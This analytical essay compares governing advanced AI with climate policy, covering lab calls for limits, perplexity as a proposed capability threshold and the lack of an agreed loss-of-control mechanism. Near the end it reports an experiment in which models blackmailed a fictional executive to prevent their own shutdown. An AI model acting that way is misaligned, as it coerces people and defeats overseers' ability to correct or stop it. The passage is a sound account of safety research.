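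OpenAI's position has shifted. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, the company argued that most uses of AI about as capable as the systems of that time should face minimal additional regulation, but it treated superintelligence as a separate problem. By September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing that labs could not safely continue "at maximum speed for much longer," as The Rundown AI reported. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards in place of voluntary safety promises, but did not specify a numerical trigger for a pause or how enforcement would work.

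These views are compatible, since AI had improved greatly in the meantime. Political spending gives outsiders more reason for doubt. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives, including president Greg Brockman, supported a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors. Seven months later Brockman was calling for limits on AI. Regulators would need ways to check whether companies obey such limits, whatever their executives say.

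### Benefits, deadlines and rivals

Restraining AI could mean giving up medical advances. As climatexai points out, climate campaigners never had to argue against a technology that might cure cancer. Second Thoughts argues that AI safety should be much cheaper than climate policy because nobody has to rebuild the world's energy system, but that comparison leaves out the benefits people would give up. If advanced AI would save lives, as Bostrom assumes, both acting early and waiting can do permanent harm.

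The size of this loss depends on what governments restrict. A ban on all medical AI would delay treatments directly, while a limit on the most powerful general systems would leave researchers free to use existing ones. Nobody knows how much medical progress depends on building more powerful systems.

The shorter timescale removes much of the dispute over discounting, as it did in Jones's model. A dollar of harm five years from now is worth 93 cents today at the Stern Review's rate and 76 cents at 5.5%, a far smaller proportional gap than for harm a century away. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* objects that Acemoglu's model of AI regulation uses the Ramsey framework from climate economics. Even if the discount rate hardly matters, someone must still decide how much weight to give future generations whose lives extinction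 would prevent.

Agreement should be easier on AI than on climate because a few companies in even fewer countries build the most advanced AI, whereas billions of people cause carbon emissions. But acting alone achieves less in AI because these companies compete directly. A country that emits one tonne less prevents most of that tonne's warming even if other countries do nothing. If an AI company with a three-month lead stops for a year, its rivals catch up after three months and continue, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only three months.

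Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers at AI companies increasingly think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

The ozone treaty may be a closer parallel for AI than the climate treaties, because a few chemical companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and AI also has few producers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. AI lacks the scientific consensus, and nobody has a safe substitute that offers the same benefits as the most powerful AI.

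International rivalry also makes agreement harder, but the climate record gives a reason not to assume it always will. Many campaigners once saw China as an obstacle to climate policy. China is still the largest emitter, but climatexai notes that the country now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined.

### The missing unit

AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which carbon taxes and carbon budgets both rely on. A tonne causes about the same warming whoever emits it, and governments can estimate emissions from the fuel people burn.

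In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can monitor their models better. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, he suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

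N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave piece i before seeing it. A lower score means better prediction.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's figures. The last column converts them into the typical probability each model assigned to the correct next piece of text, assuming OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

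| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| More recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% |

Perplexity is useful because companies can measure it during training, before they release a model, and because it has remained informative while ordinary tests have become too easy. A week after Pachocki's proposal, his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

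It is hard to decide where to set the limit. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. The table shows only a modest improvement in prediction between GPT-4 and that level, and a regulator could not have known from the scale alone that 0.8 mattered more than 0.85. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar objection to benchmarks, which can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, but a point on that scale does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger either.

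Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. This can greatly improve a model's performance without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

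A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse on the test, when they normally try to get the best score they can. A company could, for example, leave out training material that resembles the test. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) notes that perplexity would be only part of the basis for Pachocki's limits. That would answer some of these objections if the other parts covered what perplexity misses.

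A rough measure may be good enough for some rules. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power or cost to decide which developers must register their models, because a mistake would cause only unnecessary paperwork. A mistaken ban would do much more harm, and a mistaken permission might do even more.

### A trend without an agreed mechanism

Climate scientists could point to both a trend and a mechanism before governments acted. They had measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, and physicists had known since the nineteenth century that the gas traps heat. The remaining disputes in the 1990s were mostly about how much warming would follow and what it would cost. The basic physics was settled by the time of the first climate conference in 1995, although Perlo is right that there was not yet a strong consensus that people were causing the warming already observed.

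AI researchers can show that capability is rising, though they disagree about the scale. They have no agreed account of how rising capability leads to the worst outcomes. Some expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and leave time for ordinary regulation. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this view and argues against setting the gravest risks aside as speculative. Both sides can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether people could lose control of AI systems.

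Laboratory tests have produced evidence for parts of the feared mechanism. Leigh describes a simulation in which Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown, and most other leading models also blackmailed him in the same scenario. The experiment shows that models can adopt harmful strategies without being told to cause harm. But blackmailing one fictional executive is far from taking control of society, and Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

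Dahlgren observes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both debates center on a point of no return. Climate scientists can use physical models and evidence from past climates to estimate the range of temperatures at which an ice sheet might become unstable. AI researchers have no earlier loss of control to study and do not know which test score, if any, would mark the point at which people could no longer correct a system.
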